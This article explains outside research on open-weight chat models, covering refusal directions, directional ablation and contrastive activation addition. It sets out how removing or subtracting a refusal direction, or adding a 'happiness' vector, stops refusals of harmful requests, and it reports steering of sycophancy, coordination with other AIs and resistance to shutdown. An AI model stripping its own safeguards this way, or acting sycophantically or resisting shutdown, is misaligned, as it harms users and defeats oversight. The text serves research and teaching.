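# Open-weight chat models and outside research on refusal directions and activation steering

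## What downloadable weights let a researcher do

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and almost everything it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them as files. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family that included chat models, which are language models further trained to follow instructions in dialogue and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Google, Alibaba and eventually OpenAI also published the weights of chat models. With these files, people outside the companies could inspect the intermediate numbers a model computes while answering a question, and change them during the computation.

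Much of outside researchers' work with this access concerned refusal, when a model declines to do what the user asked. This work draws on activation steering and refusal directions. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal numbers while it runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. A refusal direction is a pattern in those numbers that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and that researchers can add or remove to change whether the model refuses.

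### Closed models and open weights

People can use a closed model only through its developer's website or programming interface, where they send text and get text back. Some developers also sell limited fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads example dialogues and the company trains a private copy on its own servers. The customer can query that copy but never sees its parameters.

Much of the safety research in 2023 worked within these limits. Researchers collected harmful requests, reworded them as role-play or translated them into another language, and counted the refusals. Others measured over-refusal by sending harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Such studies can completely settle some questions without anyone looking inside the model. If one rewording gets a forbidden answer, for example, then the safeguard can fail. A successful rewording amounts to an existence proof, and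 Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for existence proofs in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, which sorts research aims by the access each one needs.

Michaelov and colleagues don't accept closed models for research on mechanisms, and their reasons apply with some force to refusal. The company can change a closed model. For example, they cite GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose scores on a test of recognising prime numbers moved by as much as 60% between versions in the spring of 2023. Both GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the measurement. A chat product may also place a hidden system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) ahead of the user's words, and it may filter the reply. A researcher who gets a refusal can't tell whether the trained weights, the hidden instructions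 or the filter produced it. A fully closed model also returns only text, without the probabilities of alternative words or anything from earlier in the computation.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. This solves the first two problems fairly directly, because the researcher keeps a copy that nobody else can update and runs it with no filter and no system prompt except one they chose. The researcher can also read and save every activation, meaning the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer.

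More importantly, a researcher can repeat a run with only one thing changed. If a model refuses a request, the researcher can run the same request through the same weights and alter an activation along the way. When the model always takes the most probable next token, its output doesn't depend on chance, so any change in the reply is caused by the alteration. Michaelov and colleagues warn that hardware and software versions can shift a model's output even when the weights stay fixed, so both runs should use the same hardware and software. With a closed model, an outsider can vary only the input, and rewording a prompt changes many internal quantities at once.

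Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a review of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source asks for. An outsider may therefore work out how Llama 2 computes a refusal but have no way to learn which training examples produced that behavior. Partly for this reason, Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient for research on mechanisms.

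### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each of its starting vectors has 4,096 numbers. Google DeepMind lists 35 layers for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 60 for the 31-billion-parameter one.

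Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from the current token and those before it, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps like this, leaving out some details such as normalisation:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

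Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and $x_{1:i}^{(l)}$ contains the vectors for tokens 1 through $i$. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The plus signs matter for steering because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing that vector. Each token therefore has a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as its embedding (the vector from the lookup) and picks up a contribution from every attention step and every MLP. Something that layer 10 adds is still there for layer 30 to use, unless a layer in between cancels it. A researcher who adds a vector is doing the same kind of thing that the layers do, which makes it less surprising that the model often still produces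 sensible text afterwards.

The usual explanation for why adding a vector has an intelligible effect is the hypothesis that models represent many concepts as directions in this space. A direction is a unit vector, a particular combination of all 4,096 coordinates. Under this hypothesis, the amount of a concept present is how far the activation extends along its direction, and no single coordinate need mean anything by itself. Arditi and colleagues describe the hypothesis as widely held and cite earlier work that found directions for sentiment, truth, humour and other things. It could be true of some concepts and false of others, so researchers have to test it case by case.

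### The chat template and safety fine-tuning

Training on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. To make a chat model, the developer trains it further on dialogues in a fixed format called the chat template. One marker opens the user's turn, the instruction follows, a second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text by writing the reply.

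Chat templates differ between model families and between generations of the same family. Gemma 4 has a built-in role for system instructions, which Google DeepMind lists as new to the family, and a control marker that turns on step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Researchers therefore need to account for where in the prompt a result was measured before applying it to another model.

Arditi and colleagues focus their analysis on the marker tokens that follow the user's instruction. At these tokens the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started its reply, so if it has computed anything about whether to comply, a researcher has a good chance of finding it there.

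Chat models learn to refuse through safety fine-tuning, which developers do in different ways. Some train the model to imitate written examples of good replies, including refusals. Others use preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Arditi and colleagues class the first Qwen and Yi chat models under the first method and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the second. Having both kinds is useful because a mechanism that appears in all of these models is unlikely to be specific to one training method. Many developers, including Google DeepMind with Gemma 4, also publish the model from before this stage, so outsiders can compare the two versions and see what the later training changed.

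In an open-weight model, refusals have to come from the weights, because anyone who downloads the files can leave out any filter. Meta planned for this with Muse Spark Open, from October 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta gave the open version additional safety training to make it more robust without the surrounding guardrails, and still recommended that users add their own.

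### The models

The table lists the releases that matter most for research on steering and refusal, along with the newest ones from the same companies. Sizes are in billions of parameters. Some recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for any one token. For these, the table gives total parameters first and active parameters second.

| Release | Date | Sizes (billions) | Licence |
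|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (Meta) | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Meta's own |
| Qwen Chat, first series (Alibaba) | from August 2023 | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Alibaba's own |
| Gemma (Google) | February 2024 | 2, 7 | Google's own |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | Meta's own |
| Gemma 2 | mid-2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Google's own |
| Qwen 2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5 to 72 | Apache 2.0 for most sizes |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Google's own |
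| Qwen 3 | April 2025 | 0.6 to 235 | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 20, 120 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | about 2 and 4 (effective), 26 (4 active), 31; 12 added in June | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 | August 2026 | 27; 2,400 (95 active) | Apache 2.0 for the 27; Alibaba's own for the larger |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 (42 active) | Meta's own |

Several model families had too many versions to list usefully in a table. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 open models, dates the Llama 3.1 update to July 2024, Llama 4 to April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 to February 2026. Google kept extending Gemma 4 after its launch, announcing the 12-billion-parameter size on 3 June in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026). Google was still building new models on Gemma 4 at the start of December, when *Google DeepMind Releases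 CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) described a version that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

None of the American releases was the strongest open model by late 2026. Lambert places Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but behind two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Mozilla estimates that open models as a group trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks each can complete.

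Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the files, including commercially. The companies' own licences add conditions. The Decoder describes Google's earlier Gemma licence as more restrictive than Apache 2.0, which Google adopted with Gemma 4. Alibaba released the small Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but added limits to the licence for its larger Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open requires products to display the model's name, imposes an acceptable use policy and makes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue negotiate separately. Lambert says it permits internal research, so it shouldn't hinder someone who only wants to study activations.

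### Why 7 to 9 billion parameters is a convenient size

These models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and a GPU works fast only on numbers that sit in its own memory. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A model therefore needs about two gigabytes for every billion parameters:

$$7 \text{ billion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 14 \text{ GB}, \qquad 9 \text{ billion} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 18 \text{ GB}$$

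A high-end gaming card with 24 GB can hold either, with some room for computation. The cards in university clusters and data centres often have 80 GB. A 31-billion-parameter model likewise needs 62 GB, which agrees with Google's statement in its *Gemma 4* announcement that the largest size fits on a single 80 GB card. Llama 2 70B needs 140 GB, so it requires at least two such cards. Muse Spark Open at this precision would need more than 1.6 terabytes, or 21 of these cards, so not everyone who can download it can run it. Its mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed. Only 42 billion parameters are active for a given token, which saves computation, but the next token may use different ones, so all 816 billion have to remain accessible.

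Quantisation reduces these figures by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 drops from 54 GB to about 14 GB, and according to eWeek, Alibaba says it can then run on a laptop. But the rounding slightly changes the model's computations, and Michaelov and colleagues count it among the details that can affect behaviour. Unrounded weights are therefore safer for measuring activations carefully, if they fit in memory.

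Reading activations takes little extra memory. One token in Llama 2 7B produces 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, or about a quarter of a megabyte, so a 100-token prompt produces about 26 MB. Training takes far more, because the standard method stores several extra numbers for each weight. The total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering needs no training, which is a large part of its appeal to people with one graphics card and no budget. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters account for a third of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count, though automated systems inflate download counts.

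### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The basic method of this research is simple enough to do by hand. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but three will do.

Suppose a researcher runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a model, and records the activation at the same layer and the same place in the template each time. The harmful requests average out at (4, 1, 2) and the harmless ones at (1, 1, −2). The difference-in-means is the first average minus the second:

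$$r = (4, 1, 2) - (1, 1, -2) = (3, 0, 4)$$

The difference between the two averages is the vector $(3, 0, 4)$. Its middle coordinate is zero because the two groups have the same average there. The vector's length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 4^2} = 5$, is the distance between the averages. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction.

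Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives (1, 1, −2) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 1, 2), which is the harmful average. An individual harmless request won't be exactly at the average, but adding $r$ shifts it by the same amount in the same direction. A vector added this way is called a steering vector, and researchers often multiply it by a number to make the shift larger or smaller.

**Ablation.** Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves the rest alone. Take an activation $x = (2, 5, 1)$. Its component along $\hat{r}$ is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting that much of $\hat{r}$ gives

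$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} = (2, 5, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8, 5, -0.6)$$

The result has no component along $\hat{r}$, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The middle entry is still 5, because the difference between the groups did not involve it.

Ablation removes an activation's whole component along $\hat{r}$, whereas subtracting $r$ moves every activation by the same amount. Subtracting $r$ from $x$ would give (−1, 5, −3), whose component along $\hat{r}$ is −3, so it overshoots zero. The harmful average has a component of 4 along $\hat{r}$ and the harmless one has −1. Ablation sends both averages to the same point, (1.6, 1, −1.2), so later layers can no longer use the gap between them. Individual activations can still differ in other directions, and a model might use those differences too.

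So far $r$ is only a statistical difference, and it could reflect differences between the two sets of requests other than harmfulness, such as average length, phrasing or topic. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from collections written to test safeguards and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Finding that harmful requests score high along $r$ doesn't show that $r$ affects how the model responds.

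Addition tests whether $r$ is sufficient to cause refusal. The researcher adds $r$ while the model responds to harmless requests, which it normally answers, and checks whether it now refuses to, say, list the benefits of exercise. Ablation tests whether the component along $\hat{r}$ is necessary for refusal. The researcher removes that component while the model responds to harmful requests, which it normally refuses, and checks whether it stops refusing. Either result could occur without the other. For example, a model with two separate routes to refusal might refuse when $r$ is added but still refuse harmful requests after ablation, because the second route still works. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on thirteen chat models and report that a single direction passed both tests in every model.

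"Necessary" and "sufficient" are weaker claims here than in logic. A direction can be sufficient for refusal on the requests someone tried and fail on others, and several different directions could each pass both tests. The intervention may also stop refusals simply by damaging the model, since a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse either. Researchers therefore check that the edited model still writes coherent text and performs ordinary tasks. They can also repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length as $r$. If the random vector changes the refusal rate about as much, the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all, rather than from the particular direction.

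## First steering experiments on Llama 2 Chat

Steering vectors are older than Llama 2 Chat, and some of the early experiments used a model that had no refusals to study. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to continue web text, not to follow or refuse instructions.

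They made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The vector is the difference between the two prompts' activations at one layer, and they multiplied it by a strength $c$ before adding it to a new prompt's activations $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{+} - h_{-})$$

After the opening "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally wrote an insult. With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

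Turner and colleagues also measured the effect by having the model complete one sentence opening 200 times with a "weddings" vector and counting the completions that contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% for the unmodified model. To look for side effects, they gave the model 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with a word missing, and the vector made almost no difference to how often it found the right word. But when a later version of the paper extended the method to other models, including Llama 3 8B, the steered text was 1.5 to 3 times less fluent by the paper's own measure.

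Experiments on GPT-2-XL couldn't show whether a vector can change behaviour that a developer deliberately trained into a model. ChatGPT had that kind of training, but outsiders couldn't access its activations.

In June 2023, a month before Llama 2 was released, Li, Patel and colleagues published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which tested steering on Meta's first LLaMA model and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions that others had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained a small classifier on each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step) to tell true answers from false ones, then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate classifiers towards the average for true answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Alpaca's score for answers that were both true and informative rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. On plain LLaMA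 7B, putting a few example answers in the prompt did better than the intervention (49.5% against 43.5%), and combining the two reached only 51.4%. Li and colleagues later released a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with the same kind of edit built into its weights.

### Reading and controlling concepts in chat models

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) was the first broad study to include Llama 2 Chat. It proposed studying a model through its overall patterns of activation instead of tracing individual neurons and their connections. It divided the work into reading, which finds a direction that tracks a concept, and control, which changes the activations along that direction. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), defines the field by the same two steps.

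To detect honesty from a chat model's activations, Zou and colleagues told the model to answer honestly in one run and dishonestly in another, and recorded its activations as it processed the same response each time. Each pair of runs gives a difference vector. They used principal component analysis to find the axis along which these differences vary most, which they call the reading vector. The dot product of the reading vector with a new activation gives a score, which distinguished honest from dishonest instructions more than 90% of the time on held-out examples.

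They also found a direction for truthfulness and used it to choose answers on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Under the standard method, which selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 31.0%. Selecting the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction raised this to 55–59%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The 70B model's score rose from 29.9% to 66–70%.

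Zou and colleagues conclude that the model often "knowingly" gives false answers, and they call this dishonesty. Their results don't support a claim that strong, because the probability of an answer depends partly on how common its wording is, and a popular misconception may be a more familiar sentence than its correction. Asking the 70B model to say whether each answer was true, without using its activations, already scored 59.2%. On the 13B model, this approach scored 50.3%, slightly better than one of the three directions they tried.

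Control along a fixed direction was less effective than reading. Adding the honesty vector raised the 7B model's score from 31.0% to 34.1% and the 13B model's from 35.9% to 42.4%. A variant of Turner's method did slightly worse on both. The big gains came from what Zou and colleagues call a contrast vector, which reached 47.9% and 54.0%. To compute it, the researcher runs each question under a truthful and an untruthful instruction, takes the difference in activations, and adds it while the model answers that same question. This more than triples the computation. The method also resembles prompting, because the vector comes from two prompts about the question being answered. But Zou and colleagues report that prompting the model to be truthful didn't help on its own, so adding the activation difference seems to have contributed something.

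Their work on harmfulness used Vicuna 13B instead of Llama 2 Chat. From 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, they extracted a direction that classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Vicuna's refusals fell sharply, but the direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions more than 90% of the time. The jailbreaks apparently changed how the model used that information to produce a reply, rather than making harmful requests look harmless to it.

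Zou and colleagues tried to use this as a defence. Adding the harmfulness vector to every request would make harmless ones look dangerous too, so they made the sign depend on the activation $R$ itself:

$$R' = R + \mathrm{sign}(R \cdot v)\,v$$

The conditional rule pushes each activation further towards harmful or harmless, whichever way it already leans. Under the stronger of two jailbreaks, it raised the share of harmful instructions that Vicuna refused from 16% to 83%. It also caused some over-refusal. With no jailbreak, Vicuna followed 88% of harmless instructions, down from 94%. Adding the vector to everything gave 81% refusal of harmful instructions and 86% compliance with harmless ones, so the conditional rule was only slightly better, with a difference of five instructions out of 250 on the harmless set.

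The result that most depended on having a safety-trained model came from Zou and colleagues' work on emotions. They extracted emotion directions from short scenarios unrelated to refusal and added them to Llama 2 13B Chat while it responded to 500 harmful instructions. The unmodified model complied with none of them. It still complied with none when the sadness vector was added, but complied with all of them when the happiness vector was added. The sadness result suggests that adding just any vector wasn't enough to overcome refusal, although a random vector would have been a cleaner comparison. Compliance rates can't show whether mood affects refusal in this model or the happiness direction only overlaps with whatever carries refusal.

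On Llama 2 13B Chat, Zou and colleagues also compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable an outcome is. The direction found by a standard classifier predicted desirability most accurately, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the text. The difference between two averages did best overall across prediction, steering and removal. This is a fairly good argument for using that simple method, as most later refusal research did.

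### How contrastive activation addition works

When people talk about steering Llama 2, they usually mean contrastive activation addition (CAA). The method grew out of two online posts written in the summer of 2023 in a training programme for new AI safety researchers. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* describes a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The vector also changed scores on TruthfulQA. The follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, repeats the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is part of the training Meta used to make the chat version helpful and safe.

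The full paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), followed in December and tested the 7B and 13B chat models on seven behaviours. The first author used the surname Rimsky at the time, so many later papers cite it as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues.

Panickssery and colleagues thought that a vector from a single pair of prompts, as in Turner's method, was too noisy and didn't work consistently across behaviours. They averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair starts from a multiple-choice question with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A consents and answer B objects. The researcher makes two copies of the text, ending one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other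 with the opposite letter, and records the activation at that letter. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference:

$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \big[\, a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ is a question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the two letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at the letter. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so this is still a difference-in-means. But both averages come from the same questions, so topic, length and phrasing cancel out, which may not happen with separate sets of harmful and harmless requests.

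The letters themselves could still cause trouble, since an activation at "A" differs from one at "B" whatever the question is. Suppose, as a simplification, that the difference within a pair is a behaviour part $b$ plus a letter part $\ell$ when A shows the behaviour, and $b - \ell$ when B does. If a fraction $q$ of the questions have the behaviour at A, the average is

$$v = b + (2q - 1)\,\ell$$

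At $q = 0.5$ the letter part vanishes. At $q = 0.7$, 40% of it would remain, and the vector would partly push the model towards answering "A". Panickssery and colleagues saw activations cluster by letter. For the behaviours they studied, a second grouping, by behaviour, appeared about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, it appeared abruptly at layer 10.

The activations at one letter can contain much about a behaviour because attention brings in information from the whole question, including what each option meant. When the model continued writing after an inserted letter, it typically justified that answer, even if it would normally have argued against it.

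The researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at one layer, for every token after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They picked the layer using the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour on which they reported results, which slightly inflates the results. I doubt this matters much here, because the effect peaked at similar layers for all the behaviours.

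Meta had released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, so researchers could also test whether vectors from the base model steered the chat model. They did, most strongly between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that safety training reused existing directions instead of building new ones, at least in those layers.

### What the steering changed

The table gives the main results for Llama 2 13B Chat. Each score is the average probability, over 50 held-out questions, that the model gave to the answer that shows the behaviour. "Prompt" is a system prompt asking for the behaviour. "Corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction from humans, and "myopic reward" means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

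| Behaviour | Pairs used | Vector subtracted | Unmodified | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
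| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The label "survival instinct" is misleading. Its system prompt and scoring instructions both treat comfort with being shut down as the target, so a higher score means a weaker survival instinct.

For five of the seven behaviours, the vector worked as intended, and combining it with a prompt worked better than either alone. The exceptions were refusal and sycophancy. A system prompt telling the model to always refuse produced a refusal score of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the vector, and using both produced 0.92. With 50 questions, the 0.03 drop may well be noise, but there's no sign that adding the vector helped. However, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.56, while a system prompt against refusing lowered it only to 0.74.

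Sycophancy hardly moved, and adding the vector slightly reduced it. Adding the vector also reduced sycophancy in the 7B model, which scored 0.54 with the vector subtracted, 0.69 without steering and 0.62 with the vector added. This is awkward because the research began with sycophancy, and the paper opens with an example in which the steered model agrees that people should eat dessert for every meal. That example uses free text and a multiplier of 2, so the vector clearly has an effect, but the multiple-choice scores don't show it. CAA nevertheless became a common reference point for reducing sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, from 2026, still treats it as the standard method, but reports that it lowers accuracy when the user is right.

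Panickssery and colleagues admit that a better prompt might have narrowed the gap between prompting and steering. Other researchers later compared the two more thoroughly on Gemma 2. Averages over 50 questions can also hide individual questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, a problem that researchers examined when they later re-tested CAA.

**Open-ended answers.** Because picking a letter is an artificial task, Panickssery and colleagues also removed the answer options, let the model write freely and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. They checked a sample of the ratings by hand and mostly agreed with them. In the 7B model, the rating for myopic reward rose from 0.20 with the vector subtracted to 4.38 with it added, and sycophancy rose from 0.26 to 1.26. At this strength, the refusal vector had almost no effect on the open-ended refusal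 rating, which stayed between 4.60 and 4.62, although the same model's multiple-choice refusal score had gone from 0.42 to 0.89.

A larger multiplier does affect the writing in the paper's examples, but they also show that the "refusal" vector mixes declining harmful requests with declining to have opinions. When asked for its favourite planet, the model said it had no preferences with the vector added and chose Earth with it subtracted. Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal direction from sets of harmful and harmless instructions, so it may differ from this vector.

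**Side effects.** Multipliers much larger than this degraded the text, which limits how strongly the model can be steered. The paper tests for damage at normal strength using questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, cut down to two options each. The unmodified 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 loses nearly half of the unmodified model's margin over chance, though the paper describes the results as showing no significant effect. The largest drops came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which are changes a developer would want to make.

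### Cost, and who did the work

Making a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one rented Nvidia L40 graphics card. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the same kind of data (1,000 examples) took ten minutes on two of these cards, or about four times as much computing. Both amounts are small, and the saving probably mattered less than being able to switch off, reverse or scale the vector without any retraining.

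Fine-tuning had a stronger effect than steering on multiple-choice questions. It moved the 7B model's refusal score to 1.00 or 0.00, depending on which answers the model was trained on. For sycophancy, it generalised less reliably to free text. After the model was trained to choose the letters of sycophantic answers, its written answers were rated zero for sycophancy. Adding the steering vector to the fine-tuned model shifted written answers further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues didn't tune the fine-tuning settings, so this comparison somewhat favours steering.

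CAA is also a complicated example of outside research, because three of its six authors, Panickssery, Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger, list Anthropic as their affiliation and were outsiders only in relation to Meta. The others were at Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The model was Meta's, most of the questions came from datasets that Anthropic had published, and the team used OpenAI's GPT-4 for rating. Using Llama 2 meant the team could publish code that anyone could run on the same weights, which wouldn't have been possible with Claude. The earlier methods are clearer examples of outside research. Li and colleagues were at Harvard, and most of Turner's and Zou's co-authors were at universities or nonprofits, or worked independently.

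### Steering larger versions of Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues ran their main experiments only on the two smaller chat models. Ali, Xu and colleagues added the 70B model in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2024), a short paper accepted by a 2025 workshop. They used only the refusal questions and tried every layer in each model. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers at all three sizes, which fits layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model. Subtracting the refusal vector always had more effect than adding it.

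Their headline finding is that steering gets weaker as models grow. They fitted this curve, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the largest change in the score:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Putting the three model sizes into the fitted curve gives about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Almost all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, even though 70B is about five times the size of 13B. The curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to three models, so a close fit is no evidence for its shape, and "scaling laws" in the title overstates the result.

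The CAA results partly support the drop from 7B to 13B. The gap between adding and subtracting the refusal vector was 0.47 in the 7B model and 0.30 in the 13B model. Across all seven behaviours, the gap was smaller in the 13B model for six and unchanged for survival instinct. The choice of layer could explain part of this, since Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 in both models, which was slightly too early for the 13B model.

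Ali and colleagues suggest that subtraction works better because safety training has already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal. The scoring alone would produce some of this effect, because a score that starts at 0.78 can rise by at most 0.22 but can fall by 0.78.

They also suggest that a larger model's extra computation drowns out the added vector. If so, a longer vector, or the same vector added at several layers, might restore the effect. They list both as future work, so their results don't show whether stronger steering would work on the 70B model.

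## How often steering vectors fail when re-tested

The CAA scores for Llama 2 Chat were averages, which can rise even when steering has the opposite effect on many questions. Suppose a vector raises the model's preference for the target answer by 2 units on each of six questions and lowers it by 1 unit on each of four others. The average rises by 0.8 units, so steering appears to work even though it backfired on 40% of the questions. From 2024, several groups re-ran steering on open-weight models to look for this and other problems.

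### Questions that steer backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They used 40 datasets, mostly from a collection of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote to probe other models' opinions, personalities and attitudes to power. They made each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions, used another 10% to choose the layer and tested the vector on the remaining 50%.

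For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour ($y^+$) to the other one ($y^-$):

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. The slope is the steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its labeled effect.

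Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Each dataset had some questions with negative slopes, meaning the vector steered the model away from the intended behavior, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. A new search over layers on the worst datasets nearly always picked the same layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain these results.

The answer format explains part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters when they made the vectors, but the model could still respond more strongly to a vector when the target answer was at one letter rather than the other, or was "Yes" rather than "No". The response was stronger for B in one dataset about accepting correction and for A in one about self-awareness. The format accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

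The choice of model mattered less than the choice of dataset. The rank correlation between the datasets' steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, where 1 would mean the datasets ranked in the same order. The rankings in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B were also close to these. A behaviour that steers badly in one model will therefore probably steer badly in another, either because models don't represent it as one direction or because the dataset's questions are poor.

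Better prompts might help if the questions are the problem. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the training prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat. Some used the original CAA format, with the answer letter filled in. Others added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five example answers, or a combination of these. For each prompt type on each of 36 datasets, they made a vector from 250 samples and tested it on 500 others.

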